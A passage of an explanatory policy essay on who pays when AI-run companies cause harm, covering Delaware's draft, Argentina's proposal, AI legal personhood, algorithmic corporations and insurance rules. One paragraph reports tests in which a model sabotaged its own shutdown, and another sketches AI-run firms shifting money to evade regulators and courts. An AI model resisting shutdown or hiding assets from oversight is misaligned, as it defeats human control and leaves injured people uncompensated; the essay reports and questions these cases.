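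She would also have trouble learning whether S had enough capital. Documents that applicants and participants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. Government agencies, grand juries and the state auditor could see them, but injured people are not listed among those with access. A creditor can ask the court to dissolve an AIC for inadequate capital, but it needs evidence first. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) also raises this secrecy as an accountability question.

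Once she had sued, she could demand records directly from S and P. Those records might be unusually good, because both the agent and the member must document every action they take. But the draft requires participants to keep records of the test for only two years after they leave the sandbox, and some claims could start later than that. The AIC's certificate must also publicly name its member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate doesn't have to do.

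If P dissolved S, S could send the stranger a notice giving her as little as 120 days to submit her claim. If S rejected it, she would have 90 days to sue. People whom S didn't notify directly could have three years from a notice in a Delaware newspaper. The act would expire 36 months after it became law, possibly while some of those claims were pending. Delaware's general law would probably preserve them, but the draft has no clause preserving them.

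Insurance would have protected her better than any of these rules, but the draft doesn't require it. Its only clause on insurance lets an AIC insure against liability connected with being a member. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls AICs a new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance. That insurance covers the people who run a company, whereas an accident victim needs S to have ordinary liability insurance. If an existing licence requires liability insurance, the agency responsible should be careful about waiving it.

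### The case for the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. They think a ban would probably fail, and that without a legal home in the United States the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Giving an agent's business a legal identity creates an identifiable entity to sue for damages. The sandbox adds records, supervision, capital and a way to shut down the agent.

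Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that prepared the proposal, gave a more immediate reason at a meeting in June. He said the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

The supervision and records are an improvement over an ordinary LLC. The argument about a definite target is weaker, because the stranger can already sue S, and her problem is that S has no money. The threat of companies moving offshore also matters less than it seems, because someone who wants anonymity wouldn't apply to a committee led by state officials, and someone who only wants limited liability can already form a Delaware LLC. A small trial could still show how much harm these companies cause and whether their capital covers it, which nobody knows yet.

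Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the rules for companies to take part. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the programme wrote the case for it with the founder of a firm helping to design it.

*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from The Innovation Attorney, describes a Norm Ai system that encodes a company's limits into an agent, uses a second AI to check each action against them, and has lawyers review major transactions. This system could produce the signed records the draft requires. The draft doesn't require anyone to buy it, but Norm Ai could benefit if its way of keeping records became the standard.

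Delaware also has a financial interest in AICs. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". The Secretary of State would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. A high minimum would protect victims better but discourage companies from forming AICs. The $1,000 annual tax would raise little during a small trial, so the temptation to set a low minimum would become serious mainly if Delaware made AICs permanent.

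### Critics and the bill's progress

Critics disagree about whether the liability shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed excessively generous and that its justification was underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

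The text gives some support to both concerns. A member that meets a low minimum gets generous extra protection against agency claims. But the duty to add capital could remove limited liability almost completely, and P would still owe damages for its own carelessness. The Innovation Attorney adds that courts in other states might not honour the shield when one of their own residents is hurt, and that an AIC's activity logs could provide the evidence to defeat it.

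On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on the proposal, including details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement. The committee's press release announced an investigation into the "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency" in the plan. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

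The Delaware bill is still a draft as of December 2026. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Markovic wrote in December that it had cleared a legislative subcommittee, probably the AI commission's own sandbox group. Because the bill imposes a tax, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

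### Argentina's proposal

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of non-human corporation, according to Markovic. The term could mean a company with human shareholders and an AI manager, which would be much like an AIC, or a company with no human owner, which Delaware's draft would dissolve immediately. The second kind would be far worse for someone like the stranger, because she would have no owner to pursue once the company's money ran out.

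Argentina's existing capital rules would not help her much. Its simplified company, a popular form for small businesses, needs starting capital of only two months' minimum wage. If the new corporations followed that model without compulsory insurance, they could start with even less than S.

Argentine liability law could help the stranger much more, unless the new category came with an exemption. The country's civil code imposes strict liability for activities that are dangerous by nature or because of how they are done. This liability applies to anyone who carries out the activity, uses it or profits from it, directly or through others. If a court considered S's agent dangerous in this sense, she could claim the whole $10 million from P because P profited from the agent. She would not have to prove that P was careless or that S was a sham.

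Argentine company law also makes shareholders and controllers liable without limit if they use a company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. P could therefore be liable as a controller even after giving up its shares, if it still decided what the agent did. This rule would work better for a company without owners than Delaware's capital duty, which applies only to a member. A founder that gave up both its shares and its control would be harder to hold liable, and claimants would then depend mainly on the company's own capital and insurance.

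## Whether to give AI systems legal personality of their own

In the Delaware and Argentine proposals, the legal person is a company, and the AI only manages it. If the law made the AI itself a legal person, the agent that burned down the warehouse could have its own bank account, and the stranger could sue it directly. According to Blycha and colleagues, no AI system had this status as of November 2026.

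Corporations have legal personality, and so does New Zealand's Whanganui River, which *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) cites to show how flexible the idea is. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes the few rights that corporations and rivers have, chiefly to own property, make contracts and go to court, from the wider rights of citizens, such as voting. Only the narrower set of rights matters for compensating injured people, so a legislature could grant them without deciding whether an AI is conscious.

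### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots and to study several options, including making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would themselves owe compensation for the damage they caused. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes this kind of proposal as a practical way to keep someone "on the hook" when a victim cannot trace the harm to a particular human's fault.

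Other options on the list would have done more for victims. They included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund and showing the limits on what the fund would pay. The Parliament also suggested limited liability for makers, owners and users who paid into a fund or bought insurance together.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing "electronic person" status for robots. They argued that the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do and on the mistaken assumption that nobody could prove liability for damage robots caused. They also thought that no existing model of legal personality fitted a robot, because companies and trusts have humans behind them.

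Software can now do much of what those humans do, which weakens the point about companies. The point about proof has held up better. People who say an AI harmed them have found plenty of companies to sue, though few of these cases have reached a final judgment.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In 2019 an expert group advising it concluded that existing people and companies could and should answer for harm caused by AI systems. The group added that an electronic person would need its own money, which would in effect cap liability. Claimants would then try to get past the cap by "piercing the electronic veil". In 2020 the Parliament also said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

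### What the stranger would gain

The best argument for an AI legal person is that the victim would not have to find out which programmer was at fault. Suppose P trained the model, a second firm adapted it, a third supplied the sensor software, and S put the parts together. The stranger may be able to prove that the agent started the fire without knowing whose mistake caused it. She might have to sue all four companies and pay experts to answer each one's attempt to blame the others.

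If the agent were a legal person, E, and the law made E strictly liable, she could sue E alone and collect from its fund. The four companies could argue afterwards about who should refill it. In *Robot, Inc.* (2019), the German law professor Gerhard Wagner sees some value in this for robots assembled from different firms' parts.

Wagner also points out that a robot with no money is useless as a defendant. A law creating electronic persons would have to require capital or insurance, which the makers or users would have to pay for. If they owed nothing beyond that, they would know the most an accident could cost them, and the victim would bear the rest. How well the stranger does therefore depends on how much E has and whether P stays liable:

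| Who is liable | E's fund | She collects if P was careless | She collects if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only E | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| E, and P for its own carelessness | $200,000 | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Only E | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

If the fund holds $200,000 and the victim has no claim against P, she is worse off than under existing law, which at least lets her sue P for negligence. If the fund holds $10 million, she is fully paid, but P has little reason to be careful unless its contributions to the fund rise with the danger its agent poses.

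Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), warn that people would use AI legal persons as liability shields. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, a body with its own legal personality that governments had created by treaty to stabilize the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and Britain's highest court held that the member governments were not liable for its debts. Those creditors had chosen to deal with the council and could have asked the governments for guarantees, whereas a stranger harmed by an AI system would have no chance to ask for one beforehand.

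In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) compare robot rights to corporate rights and think robot rights could protect AI makers from accountability. In a 2020 article on the limits of legal personality, Simon Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could create AI legal persons, and that doing so would provide someone to blame when things go wrong, but he finds the arguments insufficient to show that they should.

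A legislature can give an injured stranger a single defendant more simply, by making the company that runs the AI agent strictly liable and letting it recover from its suppliers. IFS's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a paper from an American family-policy institute, favors ordinary product liability for AI that people use as a tool. For more independent systems, it suggests looking at cases about animals. American courts generally make the keeper of a wild animal pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful, so the victim can recover without the animal being a legal person.

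A compulsory fund doesn't require making the AI a legal person either. The stranger would gain mainly from the fund and from strict liability, and the law could impose both on P or S.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They designed it mainly to identify which AI did what.

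In their example, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain the name of an agent that nobody recognizes, and some of the programs involved no longer exist.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital key. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and trading partners would check an agent's permission before dealing with it, which would leave a trail back to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp could not escape responsibility by claiming that an agent had exceeded its authority.

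This would work well for payments and contracts, because the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has no key, but less well for accidents and crimes. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate an A-corp "has, as far as law is concerned, done nothing". But an agent can burn down a warehouse or break into a network without showing a certificate, and one that expects legal trouble has a reason to withhold it. A stranger harmed by an agent would need a rule that makes the A-corp responsible for every agent it runs, whether or not the agent signed anything.

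A-corp owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would not deter anything.

The second reason leaves out decisions that owners do control. P may not be able to predict what its agent will do on a given day, but it can decide whether to run the agent, how much work to give it, and how much insurance to buy. If an untested agent is expected to cause $100,000 of harm a year, making P pay for that harm would affect those decisions. It would also compensate the stranger, who needs the money whether or not P could have prevented the fire.

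The first reason is weak for P, which already has limited liability through an ordinary LLC without having to name itself publicly. An A-corp would require P to disclose its ownership and record any transfer, so P would probably use one only if the law or its trading partners required it. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short and think it may eventually be wise to require A-corps for anyone deploying a capable agent.

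Arbel and colleagues rely on courts to pierce the veil aggressively when an A-corp has too little capital. But courts seldom pierce the veil for thin capital alone, and an A-corp's signed records would help its owner show that the two were separate. Arbel and colleagues are open to broader veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if limited liability works badly.

### Whether the risk of losing resources is enough

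A rational agent running S would skip the $50,000 test because S has only $200,000 to lose. The agent might run the test if it also cares about S's future earnings, since a judgment that closes S would end them.

Suppose S keeps $1 million of profit a year, and the agent discounts future money by 10 percent a year. If S could continue indefinitely, those profits would be worth about $10 million today. Under strict liability S needs about $5.56 million at stake before the test pays for itself, so the agent would buy it. Profits of roughly $540,000 a year would be enough. This counts in favour of the A-corp, because a profitable company can have good reason to be careful even when it has little in the bank.

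P can remove S's reason to test by taking the profits. After paying P's licence fee, S keeps only $50,000 a year, an income worth about $500,000 today. Including its cash, S has $700,000 at stake, and the test would save it only about $6,300 a year. P also has little reason to insist on the test if it can move the customers to a new A-corp within a week, because it would then lose very little of its fee if S closed.

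Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, but it would also do so slowly when accidents are rare. Suppose a thousand A-corps like S skip the test, each has a 1 percent chance of an accident per year, and any accident closes the company. After ten years, about 904 would still be in business, having saved $500,000 each. If a thousand had tested instead, about 990 would still be in business. The untested companies would have caused about 96 accidents and $960 million of losses, and paid only about $19 million.

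Competition should work much better against frequent, small harms, so the A-corp is more promising for ordinary commercial misconduct than for a rare fire. An A-corp that overcharges customers every week would soon face refunds and legal claims that it can afford to pay, and the cost would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Another difficulty is that an AI agent may not mind losing one company if its copies run others. Arbel and colleagues compare this to twins, Anna and Betty, who don't care which of them succeeds as long as one does. Anna can avoid a fine by giving her money to Betty first, so the law has to punish both.

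Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may care about their copies, but a model's response to a few changed words in a prompt is weak evidence of what it cares about.

Applied to P's hundred agent companies, the twins argument supports enterprise liability, which would hold all of them responsible for the fire. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would create so many A-corps. They point out that registering and funding each one costs money, and that AT&T hasn't split into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T has to coordinate its staff and equipment, while P's agents could run their extra companies very cheaply.

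### Machine corporations that move their assets

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that letting AI systems run companies would lead to the systems being granted more and more rights. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that an AI running a company effectively gets the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. For someone collecting a judgment, the company's right to contest each seizure of its assets in court matters more.

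In Markovic's scenario, thousands of companies run by AI, called machine corporations or M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges and moves money out of the regulators' reach, into sister companies and new companies created to hold it.

The stranger would have the same problem. Suppose she wins her case against an M-corp with $3 million, and it sends the money to a sister company that afternoon. Voidable transfer law lets her pursue the sister company, but that takes months, and the money can move again in minutes. It may have reached a fifth company by the time she has a court order against the second.

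A judge could order a human owner to stop the transfers and jail them for contempt if they refused, but an M-corp may have nobody to jail. Losing that threat weakens civil judgments as well as criminal law, because even routine debt collection relies on it. In California, for example, a judge can issue an arrest warrant for someone who ignores an order to appear and answer questions about a debtor's property.

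Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and carries a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company that considers only money breaks the rule. A human manager who also faces a 10 percent chance of prison might well refuse. If the company has only $200,000 to lose, its expected loss falls to $20,000, and raising the fine would not increase it.

The scenario is hypothetical, and parts of it would be harder to carry out than they sound. American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, so thousands of court challenges would need human lawyers, whom judges can punish for frivolous filings. The Marshall Islands requires its DAO companies to have a local representative. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange can freeze an account no matter who controls it. The group would be hardest to stop if it held cryptocurrency directly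 and had few dealings with anyone who obeys American courts.

### Paying someone to be the accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have an accountable human who really controls it. Argentina's bill contains something similar. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposed "non-human corporations" would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A stranger harmed by such a company would then have a person to pursue even if the company had no shareholders.

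That person might not have much money, though. P could pay someone with $20,000 in savings to be the promoter. Unlimited liability would then add at most $20,000 to the $200,000 in the company, and the promoter could file for bankruptcy. If the same person were liable for a hundred companies, each with a 1 percent chance of an accident in a year, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one accident that year. The job would appeal most to people with little to lose, since homeowners would probably not take it without very good insurance.

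Markovic writes that Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Criminal penalties don't solve the problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rodent-infested warehouse because he had the authority to fix it. The Court also recognized a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent the violation. A hired front person could often use that defence truthfully. Removing it would punish someone who controlled nothing and leave P's managers unpunished.

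The law could instead look for the person who actually controls the agent. A regulator could ask who can stop the agent, who can change its instructions, who holds its key, and who pays the person named on the form. British law already recognizes a "shadow director", someone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow, and can make that person pay if an insolvent company traded for too long.

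Limiting how many companies one person may answer for would also help, because P would have to find and pay many more people. Neither rule makes the named person rich enough to pay for a $10 million fire, but a shadow-director rule could help the stranger trace responsibility to someone at P.

### Agent registries, opaque models and banks

Hoel and Aguirre also recommend registering AI agents. Markovic compares the proposed identifiers to licence plates, with each one tying an agent to a human supervisor. An A-corp's key would serve much the same purpose through the company. Either system would help the stranger if she didn't know whose agent caused the fire, but identifying S would not add to the $200,000 that S has.

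Licence plates help accident victims partly because most places require a registered car to have insurance. A useful register entry for S would name its owner and insurer and show how much the policy would pay. The European Parliament's register would have given similar details about a robot's fund.

Registration would also miss some of the most dangerous users, because anyone with a downloadable model can run it without telling the government. Arbel and colleagues would enforce the rules at points agents must pass through, such as American markets and suppliers of computing power. Hoel and Aguirre would rely on the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, whose updated rules could cut M-corps off from banks. These controls could stop an anonymous M-corp from opening an account, but they wouldn't affect S if one of P's employees signed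 the bank's forms truthfully.

Hoel and Aguirre's proposal on opaque agents could do more for the stranger. Some developers are training models to reason in formats that people cannot easily read, often called neuralese. The proposal would ban such reasoning and make developers bear more of the liability for harm that opaque agents cause. If P's model were opaque, the stranger would have a stronger claim against the company with $500 million.

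The rule would need a workable definition of "opaque", because a model can write fluent explanations that omit what drove its decision. Otherwise P could escape the extra liability by supplying readable logs that contain very little explanation. If P's model really were readable, the proposal would not increase P's liability.

### State bans on AI personhood

According to Hoel and Aguirre, at least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho's ban, passed in 2022, also covers animals and environmental features. North Dakota's definition of a legal person excludes AI, and Utah forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes an email from Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, who said the state wanted to protect human rights and "individual accountability".

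The bans would stop P from avoiding liability in Idaho by arguing that the agent is a separate person and that the stranger should sue it instead. But they would not affect S, because S is an LLC, and the legal person is the LLC rather than the agent that makes its decisions. The same is probably true of an A-corp or a Delaware AIC, although a court might have to decide whether recognizing an AIC from another state amounts to recognizing its agent as a legal person.

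A law meant to reach companies like S has to regulate who may run or own a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do some of this by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers, directors or managers. P could respond by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the agent recommends. The stranger would then have another person to question and perhaps sue, but S would have no more money than before.

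### What American ownership reports still reveal

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 defined a beneficial owner as a person who owns at least a quarter of a company or has substantial control over it. Companies had to report each owner's name, birth date, address and identity document to the Treasury. Since the Treasury narrowed the rule in March 2025, only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state have to file, and they can leave out owners who are "US persons", which includes American citizens and residents.

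| Company | What it must report to the Treasury |
|---|---|
| S, a Delaware LLC owned by P | Nothing |
| A Marshall Islands LLC registered in California, with a French controller living in Paris | The controller's details |
| The same LLC with an American controller | A report that can omit the controller |
| A Marshall Islands LLC that trades online and never registers in a state | Nothing |

Even when the reports exist, they would not directly help the stranger, because they are confidential. The law gives access to government agencies and some banks, but not to people with private claims. The system was also built on the assumption that a human controls every company, so it did not work well for one that only software controls.

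She could learn more by suing S and demanding records from others. Delaware requires an LLC to give its registered agent the name of a human contact, though that may be a junior employee. S's bank should have a better record, because it has to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it. If P has thousands of small shareholders, the bank's file may list only one manager. By subpoenaing the account records, she could also learn who funded S and where its money went.

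## How to set capital and insurance requirements

Registering S or naming a human behind it would help the stranger find someone to sue, but S would still have only $200,000. A legislature could require S to hold more capital or buy liability insurance before it runs the agent. In a 2005 article, Shavell compares the two requirements and finds that the better choice depends mostly on what an insurer can observe.

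### Requiring capital

A capital requirement gives S more to lose. Under strict liability, S would have reason to buy the $50,000 test once it held about $5.56 million. P could supply the money, and nobody outside the company would have to understand the test.

In Shavell's model, people can't raise their assets, so a minimum asset requirement only determines who may take part. It keeps out the poorest, who take the least care, but also some people whose activity is worthwhile. Suppose a founder with $200,000 licenses the agent from P and earns $150,000 a year from it after other expenses. The agent is worth running even if she never tests it, because the expected harm is $100,000, but a $5.56 million minimum would close her business.

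P could meet the minimum by adding $5.36 million to S. If P could earn 5 percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, adding it to S would cost P about $270,000 a year, more than five times the price of the test.

Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. If the possible harm is $10 million, a company with $9.9 million behaves almost as well as one with $10 million, so shutting it out does more harm than good. The minimum should be higher when companies can easily raise money, as a subsidiary with a rich parent can.

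The result also depends on whether care reduces the likelihood of an accident or its size. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, by Kim and Koh, studies people who can reduce only the size, and finds that it can be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay in full. For example, a $5.56 million minimum would lead S to buy the test but not its approval control, which pays for itself only when the minimum reaches $6 million.

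### Requiring insurance

Requiring insurance takes much less money up front than requiring capital. Suppose the law requires $10 million of cover. If the insurer can check whether S has bought the test, S will buy it, because the test cuts the fair premium from $100,000 to $10,000. Running the agent then costs S $60,000 a year, the same as it costs society, so S will run the agent only if it is worth running. Shavell shows that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does more good than the best capital requirement.

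If the insurer can't check whether S ran the test, S skips it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It is worse for richer companies, which had reason to be careful before they bought insurance. A company with $12 million would test if it were uninsured, but not if it had full coverage from an insurer that didn't check.

Shavell identifies a second kind of moral hazard that affects poor companies too. Paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. If S pays $50,000 for $5 million of cover, it has $150,000 left, and the test saves it $1,350 instead of $1,800.

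A low policy limit can undo the benefit even when the insurer checks everything. With $1 million of cover, running the test cuts S's premium by $9,000, from $10,000 to $1,000. S also saves about $1,700 in expected losses of its own money, but the total is far less than the test costs.

| What the law requires | S saves by testing | Does S test? | Stranger collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,800 | No | $200,000 |
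| $10 million of capital | $90,000 | Yes | $10 million |
| $10 million of cover, and the insurer checks | $90,000 | Yes | $10 million |
| $10 million of cover, but the insurer can't check | Nothing | No | $10 million |
| $1 million of cover, and the insurer checks | About $10,700 | No | About $1.2 million |

The low limit weakens the incentive for the approval control even more. The control reduces the loss from $10 million to $1 million, but the insurer pays $1 million either way, so it has no reason to offer a discount.

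The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, even a large policy would pay nothing for a fire that happened despite the test.

Checking also costs money. The premium saving exceeds the cost of the test by $40,000, so if the insurer charged S more than that for inspections, S would be better off without them. A rule-maker can find out whether an insurer rewards care by asking it for two quotes, one with the test and one without. If the quotes are the same, the insurance will compensate victims without preventing accidents.

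Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a company count its own assets toward the required amount. This can preserve good incentives when insurers can't observe care. For example, a company with $6 million would test without insurance, but would stop if it had to buy a $10 million policy from an insurer that can't check whether it tests. If it could count its $6 million and insure only the other $4 million, it would keep testing, because it would still lose nearly everything in an accident. But the rule would have to stop the company's owners from taking the $6 million out.

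*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects evidence on whether insurers make their clients safer. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited clients and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the answer, but takes the failures seriously.

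### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil and gas drilling in Texas provides some of the best evidence on these requirements. A small driller could abandon its wells unplugged, go bankrupt, and leave the state to clean up. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a promise by an outside firm to pay if the driller didn't. According to the Texas House Research Organization, a bond covering all of a driller's wells was set at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

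Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered start. From March 2002, each driller had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and the state had already assigned the renewal months. So for a year, some drillers had bonds while similar ones didn't yet, for reasons unrelated to their safety.

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Drillers leaving the industry during the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points |
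| Output of the smallest 80 percent of drillers | Down about 5 percent |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among drillers that left | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 25 percent |
| Well blowouts per active rig | Down 69 percent |

The law worked partly by changing who drilled. About 28 percent of the smallest fifth of drillers left during the first year, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. Many small drillers passed their leases to other companies just before their bonds came due, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Bonds also cost more for drillers with weaker finances and worse safety records, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

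The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on which companies left, because Boomhower could measure blowouts only for Texas as a whole. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* compares Texas with Louisiana, which didn't change its law, and the estimated fall in blowouts shrinks from 69 percent to 51 percent. That fall is still large, and the other Texas rules that changed around then were mostly procedural.

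A $25,000 bond could have such a large effect because many of these companies were tiny, with the smallest fifth taking in less than about $27,000 a year. The cost of plugging a well is also fairly predictable. A bond of that size would change almost nothing for S, because its loss is rare and fifty times its assets. The Texas results are better evidence that requirements can push out careless companies than evidence of how much an AI company should carry.

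### Estimating losses and choosing the amount

To choose an amount, a rule-maker needs to know how often accidents happen and how large the losses are, and the size of the losses is easy to underestimate. Since 1985, American law has required most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of insurance. In a report to Congress, the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA (2026), cites a 2013 study that estimated that fewer than 1 percent of truck and bus crashes cost more than the required minimums.

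A limit can cover nearly every accident and still leave much of the harm unpaid, because a few accidents account for so much of it. A group of trucking companies that wanted a higher minimum added up 8,692 of its members' settlements and found that 42 percent of the money would have been above $750,000. The group's study and the previous one used different data, and FMCSA did not verify the group's, but both could easily be right.

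There is much less data on AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI, such as S, barely appear. The study may help an insurer price a policy for a developer that faces copyright suits, but it is little help in pricing the risk of warehouse fires.

The experience of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) suggests that regulators should collect better data from the start. In 2014 the agency asked whether to raise the minimum insurance for trucking companies. It received almost 2,200 comments but gave up in 2017 because it still didn't know what higher limits would cost or by how much claims exceeded the existing ones. Many settlements are confidential, and insurers don't share their claims records. An AI insurance law could avoid this lack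 of data by requiring insurers to report every claim and settlement to the regulator without naming the victim.

Once the regulator has an estimate, the amount it should require depends on its goal. S needs about $5.56 million in combined insurance and capital for the test to pay for itself, and $10 million for the stranger to get everything she is owed. A regulator that can't require $10 million should require at least $5.56 million, because a lower amount would compensate for part of the harm without preventing any.

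The amount should also rise with the danger and size of the business. Trucking law requires more coverage for more dangerous loads, up to $5 million for some hazardous cargo. But federal rules long let an oil and gas company cover all its wells in the country with a single $150,000 bond, regardless of how many it had. By 2019, the average bond came to $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). Similarly, if P could cover a hundred agents with one $10 million policy, a flaw that made all of them fail would leave $100,000 for each victim.

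### Who should carry the insurance

Shavell thinks capital and insurance requirements are usually a bad idea when a company's only potential victims are its own customers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less or go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to be careful. People who have no dealings with an agent's operator can't do either, so the duty to insure should depend on whether the agent can hurt them. Delaware's draft bill does nearly the opposite, since its approval standard protects companies that deal with an AIC but not bystanders.

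The duty could fall on S, which knows what job the agent is doing, or on P, which knows the model. A duty on S alone is easy to evade if the regulator never learns that S exists. P could instead carry insurance for harm caused by anyone it licenses, and recover the cost through its fees. This would also answer Easterbrook and Fischel's point about taxis, because P would gain nothing by replacing its subsidiary with an unrelated company that has $200,000.

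Making P liable for S's accidents would have much the same effect as making P the insurer of S. Shavell notes that such liability improves care when the richer company can see what the poorer one does. P can see what S does with the agent as long as it runs on P's servers. Liability would work much less well for a model that anyone can download, since P wouldn't know who was using it or for what.

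### Exclusions and the victim's own claim

A $10 million policy does not help the stranger if it excludes the harm she suffered. S could buy an ordinary liability policy that covers fires but excludes harm caused by AI, and still show a regulator a certificate for the full amount. The law should therefore list the permitted exclusions and require the certificate to name the AI agent and describe its work.

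American trucking law requires insurers to add a clause promising to pay injured people up to the legal minimum even if an exclusion applies. The insurer can then ask the trucking company for the money back. Because the insurer bears the risk that the company can't repay it, it has good reason to examine the company carefully before selling the policy.

The stranger should also be able to claim directly from the insurer. In most American states, she would first have to win a lawsuit against S, and the insurer might then refuse to pay because S had reported the fire late. In Britain, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the victim and can then pursue the manufacturer.

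Two less obvious policy terms could cost her a lot. Some policies deduct legal fees from the limit, so if S's lawyers spend $400,000 of a $1 million policy, only $600,000 is left for her. Others cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If S stopped paying premiums a month after the fire and she sued the following year, such a policy would pay nothing. The law could require policies to pay legal fees on top of the limit, and require cover to continue for several years after S closes.

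### Checking that the cover still exists

S could buy a policy to get its licence and cancel the policy the next day. About 456,000 American trucking companies have to file proof of cover with FMCSA, and an insurer that wants to cancel has to notify the agency in advance. The same system would work for AI companies if someone acted on the notices. For example, P could have a duty to switch off S's agent when S's cover ended.

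Capital is harder to check than insurance because a company can transfer it out within hours. Rules for freight brokers, who arrange shipments between companies, address part of this problem. Since January 2026, a broker that relies on a trust fund must keep the fund's $75,000 in assets that can quickly be converted to cash. If the broker becomes insolvent, whoever holds the fund must tell the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which can suspend the broker.

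The test also needs to be checked repeatedly. If P replaces the model in March, an insurer that inspected the old one in January no longer knows what it is covering. An AI agent can change much more between inspections than a truck does. However, an insurer can read an agent's logs every day, and it has no comparable record of a truck driver's thoughts.

### Minimums that inflation has eroded

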